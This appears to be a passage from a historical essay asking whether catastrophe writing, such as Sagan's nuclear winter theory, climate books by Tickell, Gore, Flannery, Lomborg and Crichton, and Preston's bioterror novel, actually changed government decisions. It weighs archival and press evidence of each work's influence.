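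The Pentagon argued that if nuclear winter made war even worse for an attacker, it also made an attack less likely, so the existing weapons might deter better than before. This argument is weak because it considers only how likely a war is. The theory implied that far more people would die if deterrence failed through an accident or a misread radar screen, which is a reason to have fewer weapons. The theory also gave less support to SDI than Weinberger needed. A shield that stopped 90 percent of the roughly 9,000 Soviet strategic warheads would still let about 900 through, more than enough to burn 100 cities.

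Officials kept studying the problem. In 1985 a consulting firm warned the Defense Nuclear Agency that moving people from cities to the countryside "would not necessarily enhance long-term prospects for survival", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. Congressional auditors reviewed the evidence in GAO's *Nuclear Winter* (1986), whose subtitle emphasised the uncertainties. Headlines from the National Security Archive report that a 1988 interagency study projected "severe disruption" of food production and distribution, and that Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible".

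These studies are evidence that nuclear winter affected the government's agenda, though Congress was responsible for much of that. There is no comparable evidence that it affected decisions. No known document shows that the United States changed a war plan, cancelled a weapon or moved a target because of it, and the administration's use of the theory was largely symbolic. The country had about 23,000 nuclear warheads in both 1983 and 1988. *The Moscow Summit 20 Years Later* (Blanton and Savranskaya, 2008) reports that the treaty the two superpowers signed in 1991 reduced their strategic weapons only to about the 1982 level. That level was still many times Sagan's threshold.

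### Did Gorbachev credit Sagan?

Gorbachev ran the Soviet Union as general secretary of the Communist Party from March 1985, although another man was premier. According to Smithsonian magazine, he told Reagan at a 1988 meeting that Sagan was a major influence on ending proliferation. The magazine does not give the exact date or cite a document.

Reagan and Gorbachev met twice in 1988, in Moscow from 29 May to 1 June and in New York on 7 December. American notetakers recorded the conversations in detail. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the record of the large meeting on 30 May, does not mention Sagan or nuclear winter. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *President's Second One-on-One Meeting with General Secretary Gorbachev* (1988), the record of their private talk the next day, does not mention them either. In that talk they discussed motorcycles and a woman who had made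 a fortune selling brownies. The National Security Archive's *The President's Private Meeting with Gorbachev* (1988) covers a short conversation in New York in which they mostly congratulated each other. Blanton and Savranskaya summarise 28 American and Soviet documents on the Moscow summit without mentioning Sagan or nuclear winter.

In the 30 May record, Gorbachev, arguing against SDI, complained that Reagan listened only to scientists like Teller and ignored others, including those in Europe and the Soviet Union, who had very different views. He didn't name Sagan, though Sagan was Teller's most famous opponent. The leaders had other conversations at both summits, so Gorbachev may have mentioned Sagan in one of them. But until someone produces the passage, the story is no better supported than the one about Reagan's telegram to the director of *The Day After*.

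Gorbachev's later interviews are better evidence that the theory reached him. In August 1994 he told the Russian scientist Yuri Smirnov that when he took charge of the nuclear arsenal, he already understood its power and "knew the report on 'nuclear winter'", according to Zubok's *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*. In 2000 he told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard that Russian and American models had shown how destructive such a winter would be, and that this knowledge was "a great stimulus to us" to act. By then he was out of power and known around the world for ending the Cold War, which may have made him more inclined to recall moral reasons than financial ones.

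Gorbachev could have learned about nuclear winter from Soviet sources, without reading Sagan's articles. In his essay, Sagan thanks four Soviet scientists for organising independent checks of the theory, including Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who later headed Gorbachev's commission on SDI, and Evgeny Chazov, a cardiologist who treated the Soviet leadership. Soviet newspapers also publicised the theory, partly because it embarrassed Reagan. American analysts could not tell whether the Soviet leaders believed it. Their assessment, *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter, December 1984* (The Black Vault), says that the leaders' "private, personal perceptions" were not known.

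At the time, Gorbachev gave colleagues other reasons for disarmament. Before the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, he warned them that the Soviet Union would lose a new arms race "because we are at the limit of our capabilities". According to Zubok, Gorbachev wanted to reform the economy and could not do so while matching American weapons. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, had agreed since the 1970s that nobody could win a nuclear war. Two senior officials, Georgy Kornienko and Sergei Akhromeyev, drew up the plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000 and persuaded Gorbachev to adopt it.

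One remark by Gorbachev does resemble Sagan's argument. In 1986, soon after the Chernobyl reactor accident, he told Richard Nixon, who was visiting, that a weak country could explode all its bombs on its own territory, which would be suicide for itself and "a slow killing for the adversary". He may have been thinking of nuclear winter, but given the recent accident, he is at least as likely to have meant radioactive fallout.

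Gorbachev disliked nuclear weapons and once refused to press the button even in a training exercise. He probably took the theory of nuclear winter seriously, and it may have strengthened that dislike, which would be conceptual use. The theory is less likely to have caused his concessions. The state of the Soviet economy and the hope of stopping SDI explain them better, and both come up repeatedly in the records.

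### The Delhi Declaration

The theory had obvious appeal for countries without nuclear weapons because it implied that a war between the superpowers could starve their people too. On 28 January 1985, six leaders met in New Delhi and called on the nuclear powers to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons and to keep weapons out of space. The six were Prime Ministers Rajiv Gandhi of India, Olof Palme of Sweden and Andreas Papandreou of Greece, and Presidents Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina, Miguel de la Madrid of Mexico and Julius Nyerere of Tanzania.

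Their declaration warned that even a limited nuclear war would bring a nuclear winter and might turn the Earth into "a darkened, frozen planet", and said this made preventing such a war still more urgent. The theory had clearly reached these heads of government, or at least the people who wrote for them, and they issued the declaration within fifteen months of Sagan's announcement.

But the group had already called for a halt to testing, production and deployment in May 1984, when Gandhi's mother, Indira, was still prime minister. An international network of legislators had organised the initiative, and Palme had worked on disarmament for years. Nuclear winter helped the leaders explain why the arms race mattered to countries such as Tanzania, but it did not create their policy.

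The results were also modest. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, and the six urged both superpowers to make the pause permanent and offered to help verify it. Reagan refused to join, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. Rajiv Gandhi himself, by most accounts, authorised work on an Indian bomb at the end of the decade, and India tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

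New Zealand's government responded more practically by funding a study of how the country would cope after a nuclear war in the Northern Hemisphere. It used some of the compensation France had paid for sinking the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior*. The researchers reported in 1987 that New Zealand could probably feed itself but would struggle without imported fuel, medicines and spare parts. The government did little to prepare. Its ban on visits by nuclear-armed ships came from an older campaign.

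### What historians disagree about

Most historians think the theory of nuclear winter did little to change policy. Lawrence Badash's *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), the fullest history of the theory, describes how the Pentagon fitted it into existing policy by arguing that the arms build-up would prevent war and therefore nuclear winter.

The historian Paul Rubinson thinks this underrates the influence of nuclear winter. He argues that the theory affected the American debate over nuclear weapons even while scientists and politicians were still disputing it, and that it also found an audience in the Soviet Union. There is good evidence for this. Congress held several hearings and made the Pentagon respond in writing, which it probably would not have done for a novel. In the Soviet Union, both official scientists and independent peace activists took up the theory, so it was not only government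 propaganda.

Rubinson and the sceptics can both be right, because Rubinson is mainly describing a change in what people argued about, while the sceptics are looking for changes in weapons. Wittner makes a broader case for the critics' influence in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*. He interviewed Reagan-era officials and concluded that the government did listen to opponents of the arms race. But the freeze movement was large before anyone had heard of nuclear winter, so his evidence can't show how much the theory added.

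### The science since the Cold War

When Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, Sagan warned that the smoke might disrupt farming across South Asia. It stayed too low to do so, and the error, which he later acknowledged, damaged his credibility. The fires showed how much nuclear winter depends on the height of the smoke, but they did not disprove the theory, since burning wells release much less heat in one place than a burning city.

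Modern climate models have again produced some of the colder forecasts. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues found that 150 million tonnes of soot, close to the amount of city smoke in the 1983 paper, would cool the planet by an average of 7 to 8 degrees and keep it cold for years. A 2022 study in Nature Food estimated that a war between the United States and Russia producing that much soot could kill more than five billion people through famine. Both studies started with the soot already high in the atmosphere. In 2018 a team at the Los Alamos laboratory modelled the fires of a war between India and Pakistan and found that little soot would get that high. Robock's group replied that the team had assumed too little fuel in the cities. Researchers still disagree about what would burn and how high the smoke would rise, as they did in 1983.

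Congress asked the US National Academies to re-examine nuclear winter, and their committee reported in June 2025. It examined each step from weapons to fires, smoke, climate, crops and society, and found serious gaps in the knowledge of almost every one. The committee did not endorse a single estimate of cooling or deaths, and recommended that government agencies run different models on the same scenarios to find out why the results differ.

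In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to set up an independent scientific panel to study the effects of nuclear war, which the UN had last studied in 1988. Ireland and New Zealand led the proposal. France, Russia and the United Kingdom, all of which have nuclear weapons, voted against it. The panel has 21 members and is due to report in 2027.

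## Climate books and the leaders who read or wrote them, from 1988

Carl Sagan tried to influence governments mostly through magazines, television and congressional hearings. Crispin Tickell, who also wrote about a climate threat, worked for the government he wanted to persuade.

### Thatcher and Crispin Tickell

Tickell was a British diplomat who spent a sabbatical at Harvard in the mid-1970s studying how climate affects politics. He recalled in Varsity's *Sir Crispin Tickell* that he could read all the literature in about three months. He published *Climatic Change and World Affairs* in 1977.

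Margaret Thatcher became prime minister two years later and showed no interest in the subject. When the government's chief scientist, John Ashworth, tried to brief her around 1980, she asked incredulously whether she was supposed to worry about the weather, according to the climate history website All Our Yesterdays. Tickell was already lobbying for action and writing to the press, also without success.

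Tickell's chance to persuade Margaret Thatcher came in May 1984. According to Darwall's *Thatcher* (2013), she was flying back from Paris when she asked her officials for new ideas for the coming G7 summit in London. Tickell suggested climate change and briefed her in Downing Street the next day. DeSmog's *How Margaret Thatcher Came to Sound the Climate Alarm* (2014), which draws on an interview with Tickell, says he explained the science some weeks later, while they were washing dishes after a meeting at the House of Commons. In both versions he persuaded her in person. The summit's communiqué mentioned climate change, and the leaders told their environment ministers to report back the following year.

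By 1988 Tickell was ambassador to the United Nations. He called on Thatcher during his summer holiday and suggested a major speech on global warming, and she spent two weekends working on a draft with an adviser, George Guise. On 27 September she delivered *Speech to the Royal Society (climate change)*, in which she said that people might have "unwittingly begun a massive experiment with the system of this planet itself". She credited the president of the Maldives with making her realise the danger of rising seas. She did not mention Tickell or his book.

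None of these accounts says that Thatcher read the book, but Tickell, its author, explained the subject to her himself. Varsity credits the book with making him an adviser to successive governments, and writing it did make him an expert. But his access to Thatcher seems to have mattered much more. He would have been a senior official without the book, and it had been out for seven years, five of them with Thatcher in office, before he got her attention.

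Thatcher had other reasons to listen in 1988. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *MT's private files for 1988* describes her looking for issues that voters would care about once economic problems receded. Scientists had found the hole in the ozone layer, and that June the NASA scientist James Hansen had told the US Senate that global warming had begun. Mahony and Hulme (2016), in *Modelling and the Nation*, reject the common explanation that she listened because she was a trained chemist, pointing out that she had the same training in 1980, when the subject did not interest her.

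An early draft of Thatcher's speech proposed a world levy on fuel prices. Nigel Lawson, the chancellor, called such ideas "political dynamite" and had the line cut. After the speech, Tickell wrote to her private secretary that the next step was to "make sure that something happens" (Tickell, in *Environmental Affairs*).

The main result was the Hadley Centre for Climate Prediction and Research, which Thatcher opened in May 1990 and which began with a contract worth £5.7 million a year. Mahony and Hulme trace it mainly to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. John Houghton, who ran the Met Office, Britain's weather service, proposed an expanded research programme four days after attending the panel's first meeting in November 1988. He later said the IPCC "was key to that". Thatcher's interest must have made the money easier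 to get, but British scientists would have needed better models for the panel's work anyway.

At the opening she also announced that Britain would cut its carbon dioxide emissions in 2005 to as much as 30% below the projected level, if other countries did their share. This meant only returning to the 1990 level, five years later than other European governments wanted. Emissions fell in the 1990s, largely because power companies replaced coal with cheaper gas.

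The Hadley Centre has lasted, but Thatcher's conviction did not. In *Statecraft* (2002) she renounced her earlier views on climate change, according to Montague (2018), in *Who drove Thatcher's climate change u-turn?*

### Earth in the Balance

Al Gore was a senator when he published *Earth in the Balance* in January 1992, and he became Bill Clinton's vice president a year later. The book called for a worldwide environmental programme on the scale of the Marshall Plan. It also proposed a tax on carbon dioxide, offset by cuts in other taxes, and an end to the internal combustion engine within about 25 years.

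In February 1993 Clinton proposed a broad tax on energy, which Gore had supported inside the White House. The BTU tax, named after the British thermal unit, charged most fuels by their heat content. Gore's book had proposed taxing carbon, which would have hit coal hardest and spared nuclear and hydroelectric power, both of which the BTU tax covered. Clinton wanted to use the money to reduce the budget deficit, whereas Gore had suggested returning it through other tax cuts. The deficit was the main reason for the tax, and a president with a different deputy might well have proposed something similar.

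The House of Representatives passed the budget containing the tax by 219 votes to 213, but senators from oil-producing states refused to accept the tax. Congress settled for raising the fuel tax by 4.3 cents a gallon, and even that needed Gore's tie-breaking vote in the Senate.

Gore had a clearer effect on the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emissions limits for rich countries. American negotiators had proposed returning emissions to 1990 levels. Gore flew to the conference in December and publicly told them to be more flexible, and they agreed to a cut to 7% below 1990 levels. But the Senate had voted 95 to 0 that summer against any treaty that would seriously harm the economy or that, like Kyoto, exempted developing countries from limits. The administration signed the protocol in 1998, but Clinton never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush abandoned it in March 2001.

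Gore's actions are poor evidence that the book had any influence. He had been holding hearings on global warming since the early 1980s, so his convictions explain both the book and the lobbying. He would probably have made the same trip to Kyoto without writing it. Having a bestselling author in the White House also did not change the votes in the Senate.

### Gordon Campbell and The Weather Makers

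Gordon Campbell was premier of British Columbia, not a national leader, but he could set taxes in the province, and in 2008 he introduced North America's first revenue-neutral carbon tax. He is said to have been converted to climate action after reading *The Weather Makers* (2005) by the Australian scientist Tim Flannery.

Flannery's book was well known in the province. In *Climate change hero’s message hits*, Bartosh describes Flannery filling a 950-seat hall in Vancouver on Easter Monday 2006, during a tour of Canada to promote the book, and leaving to a standing ovation. Campbell has said he decided to act on climate change that autumn.

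Campbell's own account only partly supports the story. In an interview for Corporate Knights' *Why Campbell’s carbon tax gamble proved a good bet*, he recalled a trip to Asia, a conversation with Arnold Schwarzenegger, then governor of California, and a book on climate change that "seemed to miss the point". He said the book suggested that climate change was about what other people could do, when the key was to start with yourself.

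Campbell did not name the book. If it was *The Weather Makers*, his description is odd, because Flannery ends it with advice on how readers can cut their own emissions. Campbell may have meant a different book or misremembered this one when he spoke some nine years later. Either way, he said he was reacting against the book, which is a kind of influence but not the conversion in the anecdote.

Another book, *Tax Shift*, is more likely to have influenced the tax. Published in 1998 by a Seattle research group now called Sightline, it argued for taxing pollution more and income less. Campbell, then leader of the opposition, asked for a meeting and said he loved the book. By Sightline's account, he added that his party would only lower taxes in its first term but might shift them in its second. He won his second term in 2005.

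Sightline had an obvious interest in telling this story, and told it about a decade after the meeting. But the finance minister was still considering the tax when Sightline published the story, so there was no famous success to claim credit for yet. The remark also fits what Campbell did. *Tax Shift*, however, is a policy proposal rather than a catastrophe book.

Campbell had many other prompts. Warmer winters had let the mountain pine beetle destroy forests across the interior of the province. Elizabeth May, a Green member of parliament who says she was involved in the origins of the tax, told the House of Commons that the beetle drove him to introduce it (openparliament.ca (2024)). In *The Carbon Tax Question*, Baylis (2024) reviews Thomas Pedersen's history of the tax, which also cites a global climate movement and favourable politics. More than one of these causes could have been enough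 on its own to make Campbell want a climate policy, and public concern was also rising across Canada.

They do not explain why Campbell chose a carbon tax, which few politicians would have risked. Beers (2009), in *Campbell's Global Warming Game*, accused him of quieting environmentalists while helping the oil sands and building freeways. But by June 2007 Campbell had set a target of cutting emissions by 33% by 2020 and was demanding plans from his ministries. Viewpoint Vancouver (2007) thought he was sincere. That year, seventy economists at the province's main universities wrote to the government asking for a carbon tax. As a conservative who had already cut income taxes, Campbell liked a tax that would not make the government bigger.

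### How the carbon tax worked

A carbon tax charges for each tonne of carbon dioxide that a fuel releases when it burns. Burning a litre of petrol releases a little over two kilograms, so a tax of C$30 a tonne comes to about seven cents a litre. A company that can avoid a tonne of emissions for C$20 will do so, but one that would have to spend C$50 will pay the tax instead.

Peet and Harrison, in *Historical Legacies and Policy Reform*, describe British Columbia's carbon tax as close to the textbook ideal. It covered fossil fuels burned in the province, with no exemptions for any industry or region. The government returned all the expected revenue, two-thirds through lower personal income taxes and one-third through lower corporate taxes, with a credit for people on low incomes. It also paid every resident a one-time C$100 dividend in 2008. The income tax cuts did not depend on how much fuel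 people used, so a driver who received as much as she paid could still save money by driving less.

| Date | Rate per tonne | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | C$10 | The tax begins, with C$5 increases planned each year |
| July 2012 | C$30 | The planned increases end, and Campbell's successor, Christy Clark, freezes the rate |
| April 2018 | C$35 | A new government resumes the increases and stops returning all the revenue through tax cuts |
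| April 2024 | C$80 | The rate reaches its peak, adding nearly 18 cents to a litre of petrol |
| April 2025 | None | The province ends the tax for consumers |

The tax was unpopular at first, especially in the north, where local politicians complained about long drives and temperatures of minus 35. Peet and Harrison show that the complaint about driving was mistaken. The average commute was 7.4 kilometres in Vancouver and 2.5 in the northern town of Fort St. John. They attribute the anger largely to an older feeling that the provincial government neglected the region.

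The opposition New Democrats fought the 2009 election on the slogan "axe the tax" and lost. Campbell told Pedersen that his party won because of its position on climate, which could have moved the three or four per cent of votes that decide elections there (The Tyee (2024)). Some environmentalists may have switched to him, but he was also lucky. World oil prices peaked in the month the tax began and then collapsed, so drivers were paying less for petrol by the time they voted. *Climate policy in British Columbia*, a study in Frontiers in Climate, also attributes the tax's survival partly to luck.

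### Did the tax reduce emissions?

In 2015 the economists Brian Murray and Nicholas Rivers reviewed the available studies and concluded that emissions were 5% to 15% lower than they would have been without the tax. In a 2022 paper, Felix Pretis compared British Columbia with other provinces and found that the tax had cut transport emissions by about 5%, but he could not detect an effect on the province's total emissions.

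These findings differ less than they seem to, because an effect of a few per cent is hard to distinguish from normal economic fluctuations, and at seven cents a litre the tax was smaller than many changes in the price of petrol. The province's total emissions were no lower in 2019 than in 2007, although its population had grown by nearly a fifth. The government dropped the 2020 target in 2018.

Other policies may have achieved more than the tax. Jaccard, an economist who helped design the province's climate policy, says flexible regulations "quietly do the heavy lifting". One of them led the public electricity company, BC Hydro, to cancel coal and gas plants it had planned. The Frontiers in Climate study also finds that some of the province's other measures cut emissions more than the tax and drew less criticism.

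From 2019 the Canadian federal government required every province to put a price on carbon, but by 2024 the charge on consumers had become a political liability across the country. In March 2025 the new prime minister, Mark Carney, abolished the federal consumer charge from 1 April. This led British Columbia's premier, David Eby, to end the provincial one on the same day, though he kept a separate system for large industrial emitters.

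The tax lasted nearly seventeen years, and Campbell's part in it is much easier to establish than Flannery's. Other premiers, whose voters had read the same bestsellers, did not make the same choice. A book may have helped put climate change on Campbell's mind in 2006, but the tax itself probably owed more to economists, to his dislike of income tax, and perhaps to *Tax Shift*.

### Lomborg and the Danish government

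Two books from the same period argued that leaders should worry less. In *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (English edition, 2001), the Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg argued that most environmental trends were improving. He accepted that people were warming the planet but thought the Kyoto Protocol would cost far more than it was worth.

Anders Fogh Rasmussen became Denmark's prime minister that November, leading a centre-right government that wanted to spend less on the environment. Within months the government set up an Environmental Assessment Institute and made Lomborg its director. The institute's task was to work out how Denmark could get the "most environment for the money", according to Times Higher Education's *Danes appoint critic to green think-tank* (2002). Grist reported that opponents saw the appointment as more evidence that the government meant to dismantle the country's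 environmental policy.

The book made Lomborg famous, and Rasmussen probably would not have appointed him without it. Few writers on catastrophe, whether they warned of it or doubted it, have been rewarded so directly. The book had less effect on policy. The government already wanted to cut environmental spending when it appointed Lomborg, and he gave it arguments for doing so.

Scientists complained about the book to the Danish Committees on Scientific Dishonesty. At a joint meeting in June 2002, some members said the book fell so far short of scientific standards that the committees should not consider it. In January 2003 the committees nevertheless ruled that the book was scientifically dishonest, though they did not find that Lomborg had deliberately misled readers. The science ministry overturned the ruling that December, partly because the committees had not documented the errors properly.

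Lomborg resigned in 2004, and in 2007 the government merged the institute into another advisory body. By then Rasmussen had changed his position on climate policy. In 2006 he adopted the long-term goal of freeing Denmark from fossil fuels, and his government later secured the 2009 United Nations climate conference for Copenhagen. Denmark stayed in the Kyoto Protocol throughout.

### Crichton at the White House

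Michael Crichton's thriller *State of Fear* came out in December 2004. Its villains are environmentalists who stage disasters to frighten people about global warming. Crichton added footnotes and an appendix to persuade readers that the danger was exaggerated in real life too.

Discover's *The Full Barnes Treatment of Bush and Crichton* reproduces a passage from the journalist Fred Barnes's admiring book about George W. Bush. Barnes writes that Bush "avidly read" Crichton's novel, and that his political adviser, Karl Rove, arranged for Crichton to visit the White House early in 2005. Bush and Crichton talked for an hour and were "in near-total agreement". According to Barnes, the White House kept the visit quiet for fear of angering environmentalists.

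When the story came out a year later, the White House confirmed that Bush had met Crichton but said Barnes had given a false impression of the president's views. Mooney (2006), in *The Times Gets Crichton*, reports that a spokeswoman pointed to Bush's speeches on the subject. She had reason to play down the meeting, but she disputed only Barnes's account of Bush's views.

There is good evidence that *State of Fear* reached Bush, but almost none that it changed a decision. He had abandoned Kyoto more than three years before the novel appeared. The Los Angeles Times' *Taking a look at Bush with stars in his eyes*, a review of Barnes's book, says only that the meeting reinforced what Bush already believed. His policy did not obviously harden afterwards. In 2007 he asked Congress to help cut petrol use by 20% in ten years and signed a law on more efficient cars, though mainly to reduce the country's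 dependence on foreign oil.

A book may reach a leader more easily if the leader already agrees with it. Crichton visited the White House within months of publication, while Tickell waited seven years for his conversation with Thatcher. Leaders' staff often decide which authors they meet, and Rove had little reason to bring in someone who would tell Bush that his policy was wrong. But Crichton was one of the world's best-selling novelists, so fame could also explain his invitation. Kennedy heard about *Silent Spring* within weeks too, even though it criticised his own government's spraying programmes, but some of his officials already agreed with Carson.

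A book can also change less when the leader already agrees with it. Bush and Crichton could talk for an hour without either having to reconsider anything. Rasmussen got more use out of Lomborg because Rasmussen needed someone to run an institute and defend its conclusions in public. The White House was hiding Bush's meeting with Crichton, so it could hardly use *State of Fear* to win support for its policy.

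### Recent bestsellers

Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *The Ministry for the Future* (2020) opens with a heatwave that kills millions in India. A new international agency then tries to force governments and central banks to act, partly by persuading the banks to pay people in a new currency for keeping carbon out of the air. Barack Obama listed it among his favourite books of 2020, but by then he had been out of office for nearly four years. Robinson spoke at the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow in 2021. No head of government is known to have ordered a review or changed a policy because of the novel, and central banks have not adopted the currency.

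There is no better evidence that a head of government acted after reading David Wallace-Wells's *The Uninhabitable Earth* (2019), another widely read book about how bad warming could become. In a climate speech to the United Nations in 2021, Boris Johnson quoted Toby Ord, a philosopher better known for writing about the risk of human extinction, rather than Wallace-Wells.

Bill Gates, a founder of Microsoft, had more influence on climate law than these writers. He published *How to Avoid a Climate Disaster* in 2021 and the next year lobbied Joe Manchin, the senator whose vote Joe Biden needed for a large package of clean energy subsidies. Manchin eventually agreed, and Biden signed the law in August 2022. Gates knew Manchin before the book came out, and his wealth and energy investments would have given him access to senators without the book.

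## The Cobra Event and Clinton's defences against biological attack

Richard Preston's thriller *The Cobra Event* alarmed Bill Clinton a few years before George W. Bush talked with Michael Crichton. Bush's staff kept quiet about that conversation, but Clinton recommended Preston's book to friends and officials, and named it when two reporters asked how he had become interested in germ weapons.

Preston was already famous for *The Hot Zone* (1994), a non-fiction bestseller about the Ebola virus. In *The Cobra Event* (October 1997), a deranged scientist releases an engineered virus in New York. It combines smallpox, the common cold and an insect virus, and its victims chew off their own lips and fingers. According to *Germs* (2001), a book by three New York Times reporters that Liptak quotes in *Pathogen induced collapse*, Preston thanked more than a hundred experts and told readers the science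 was "real or based on what is possible".

### From Hilton Head to the stockpile

Clinton heard about the novel in late December 1997 at a private gathering in Hilton Head, South Carolina, where the geneticist Craig Venter urged him to read it. In his memoirs, quoted in *Terrorists and biological weapons* (Wright, 2006), Clinton says he had just asked Venter whether terrorists could "combine smallpox with another deadly virus". If so, he was worried before he opened the book. But he published the memoirs in 2004, and the weapon he remembered asking about closely resembles the one in the novel, so he may have been recalling the plot.

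Clinton soon began asking people, including Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, what they thought of the book. After a White House meeting on another subject, he took John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, into the Oval Office and asked whether a terrorist could really carry out the kind of attack it described. Hamre answered that the scenario was "theoretically plausible".

| Date | Event |
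|---|---|
| Late December 1997 | Venter recommends the novel to Clinton |
| Early 1998 | Clinton asks Hamre whether the plot is plausible |
| March 1998 | Senior officials struggle with an imaginary virus in a secret exercise |
| 10 April 1998 | Clinton and his cabinet meet seven outside experts |
| 22 May 1998 | Clinton announces new counter-terrorism directives and a civilian stockpile of medicines |
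| 8 June 1998 | He asks Congress for an extra $294 million |
| 21 October 1998 | He signs a law that includes $51 million for the stockpile |

Richard Clarke, who ran counter-terrorism at the White House, organised the March exercise. He wanted more money for biological defence, and the national security adviser, Sandy Berger, had told him to frighten the cabinet into wanting it too. A genetic engineer, William Haseltine, devised an imaginary virus that looked like smallpox, so that the government would vaccinate people against the wrong disease. The forty or so officials had little idea how to respond. Nobody at the exercise discussed whether terrorists could make such a virus.

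In April Clinton raised the novel's themes with the experts and asked whether his fears were reasonable. Nearly all of them said yes. This was predictable, because three of the seven had helped the White House choose the group: the Nobel prize-winning geneticist Joshua Lederberg, Venter, and Frank Young, who had run emergency preparedness for the Public Health Service. Only Barbara Rosenberg, a biologist and arms control campaigner, emphasised strengthening the international treaty against biological weapons.

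The experts then sent the White House a spending plan. Young had suggested about $100 million a year, but Lederberg insisted on at least five times as much. Clinton adopted several of the experts' ideas in his speech at the Naval Academy in Annapolis on 22 May. *Preparedness for a Biological Weapons Attack* (1998), a White House fact sheet issued that day, promised better disease surveillance, training for emergency crews, research on new vaccines, and "an unprecedented civilian medical stockpile". A presidential directive, PDD-62, made Clarke the national coordinator for counter-terrorism.

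### What the programme cost

Accounts of the programme give very different sums, mostly because they cover different things.

| Sum | What it was for |
|---|---|
| Almost $2 billion | The experts' proposal for civilian biological defence over five years |
| $420 million | The part of that proposal set aside for a stockpile |
| $294 million | Clinton's extra request for 1999, for defence against both chemical and biological attack |
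| $51 million | The stockpile's first budget, for 1999 |
| $10 billion | Clinton's request for 2000 to counter terrorism of every kind |

The White House's *President Requests Additional Funding for Protection Against Biological and Chemical Terrorism* (1998) divides the $294 million into $94 million for the stockpile and disease surveillance, $10 million for medical research, and $190 million for equipment, training and planning. Journalists often rounded the total to $300 million. A Ted Rall cartoon published on 1 May, before Clinton had made the request, had him allocating $370 million, which matches none of the official figures.

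The $10 billion that the White House (1999) announced the following January is the easiest figure to misread, because most counter-terrorism money was not for defence against biological attack. According to budget tables in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *FY 1998-2001* (2008), the government ended up with $8.4 billion for counter-terrorism in 2000. About $1.5 billion of that was for defence against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, including only $52 million for the stockpile.

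The same tables show the health department's share rising from $15.9 million in 1998 to $173.1 million in 1999. The novel probably does not explain the whole increase, because the White House said in June that its $94 million would almost double what the department had already requested for 1999. Unless the White House was counting different programmes, the department had asked for roughly $100 million in a budget that officials would have drafted mostly before Clinton went to Hilton Head. The novel is more likely to have influenced the stockpile, since it had no money in 1998.

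### What came before the novel

In March 1995 a Japanese cult, Aum Shinrikyo, released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 12 people. That year Clinton signed a counter-terrorism directive, PDD-39, which made the Public Health Service responsible for medical help after a chemical or biological attack. In 1996 Congress passed the Nunn-Lugar-Domenici law, which provided $42.6 million to prepare the country for such attacks. The largest part, $16.4 million, was for training local emergency crews, and the programme eventually covered the 120 largest cities.

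Other preparations were already under way when Preston published. The Marines had formed a special response unit in April 1996, and the administration wanted another $48 million for the Pentagon's part in domestic preparedness, according to Government Executive's *Deadly Strike* (1997). In October 1997 a Pentagon advisory panel recommended adding $1 billion to the military's chemical and biological defences. The next month the defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax would kill half the population of Washington. The claim was wildly exaggerated, but it shows that at least one cabinet member was already keen on biological defence.

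Cohen's immediate concern was Iraq, which was obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors. Preston had written in The New York Times about Iraqi germ weapons just before his appearance, and Salon (1997) asked whether American intelligence had "co-opted" the novelist to win support for military action. Nobody has shown that it did, though Preston had official help.

Lederberg had been pressing the case longer than almost anyone. In 1996 he co-wrote an editorial in the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA) arguing that germ attacks could kill as many people as nuclear weapons, but that medical preparations could greatly reduce the toll. He was also behind the journal's special issue on the subject in August 1997, and gave Clinton a copy at the April meeting. Wright thinks no one outside the government did more to persuade it that the threat was urgent. Lakoff, in *Unprepared*,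 describes a wider group, including Clarke and the smallpox expert Donald Henderson, that wanted a huge increase in spending on medical research and public health.

### One source or two?

Some of the people who briefed Clinton had also helped Preston. Young and Bill Patrick, who had once made germ weapons for the US Army, advised him on the novel. Richard Danzig, a senior Navy official who had long warned about biological attacks, introduced Preston to people in government and offered literary suggestions. Lederberg reportedly persuaded Preston to replace anthrax with an engineered virus, and to have the killer die of it to discourage imitators.

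If the story about Lederberg is true, he helped to shape the novel's plot and also helped to choose the panel of experts Clinton asked to judge whether it was realistic. The experts' agreement with the book was therefore weak evidence that the danger was real. Lederberg's involvement also makes the book harder to separate from the campaign for biological defence. There is no sign that the campaigners planned for the novel to reach the president. But Venter, who recommended it, used the April meeting to ask for federal support for gene sequencing, which was his business.

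The evidence that the novel put biological attack on Clinton's agenda is still unusually strong. He questioned Hamre because of it, and aides said within months that he had told intelligence experts to assess it. Its effect on his decisions is less certain. Clarke wanted the money anyway, and had arranged the exercise partly to prepare the cabinet for the meeting with the experts. Steven Simon, one of Clarke's aides, thought Clinton had made up his mind about the threat before that meeting, but the novel or three years of warnings since the Tokyo attack could have persuaded him.

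The book's most likely effect was to speed up the programme. According to TIME, the Washington Post reported in May 1998 that some officials were surprised at how fast Clinton and his staff had moved. The programme's contents came from the experts. Antibiotics would have been useless against Preston's virus, and the White House said it would choose medicines for the germs that terrorists or hostile countries were most likely to have.

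### Did fiction inflate the threat?

*Science-Fiction Policy* (MIT Technology Review, 1998) called the programme an "exaggerated response to a work of science fiction". C. J. Peters, a leading expert on dangerous viruses at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said of the novel's virus that there was "no way in hell it would work". Norton Zinder, a molecular biologist, accused those promoting the threat of "making a living out of scaring people". The article argued for spending the money on diseases already killing people. Tuberculosis had killed 3 million in 1997, while Ebola killed about 25 people in an average year.

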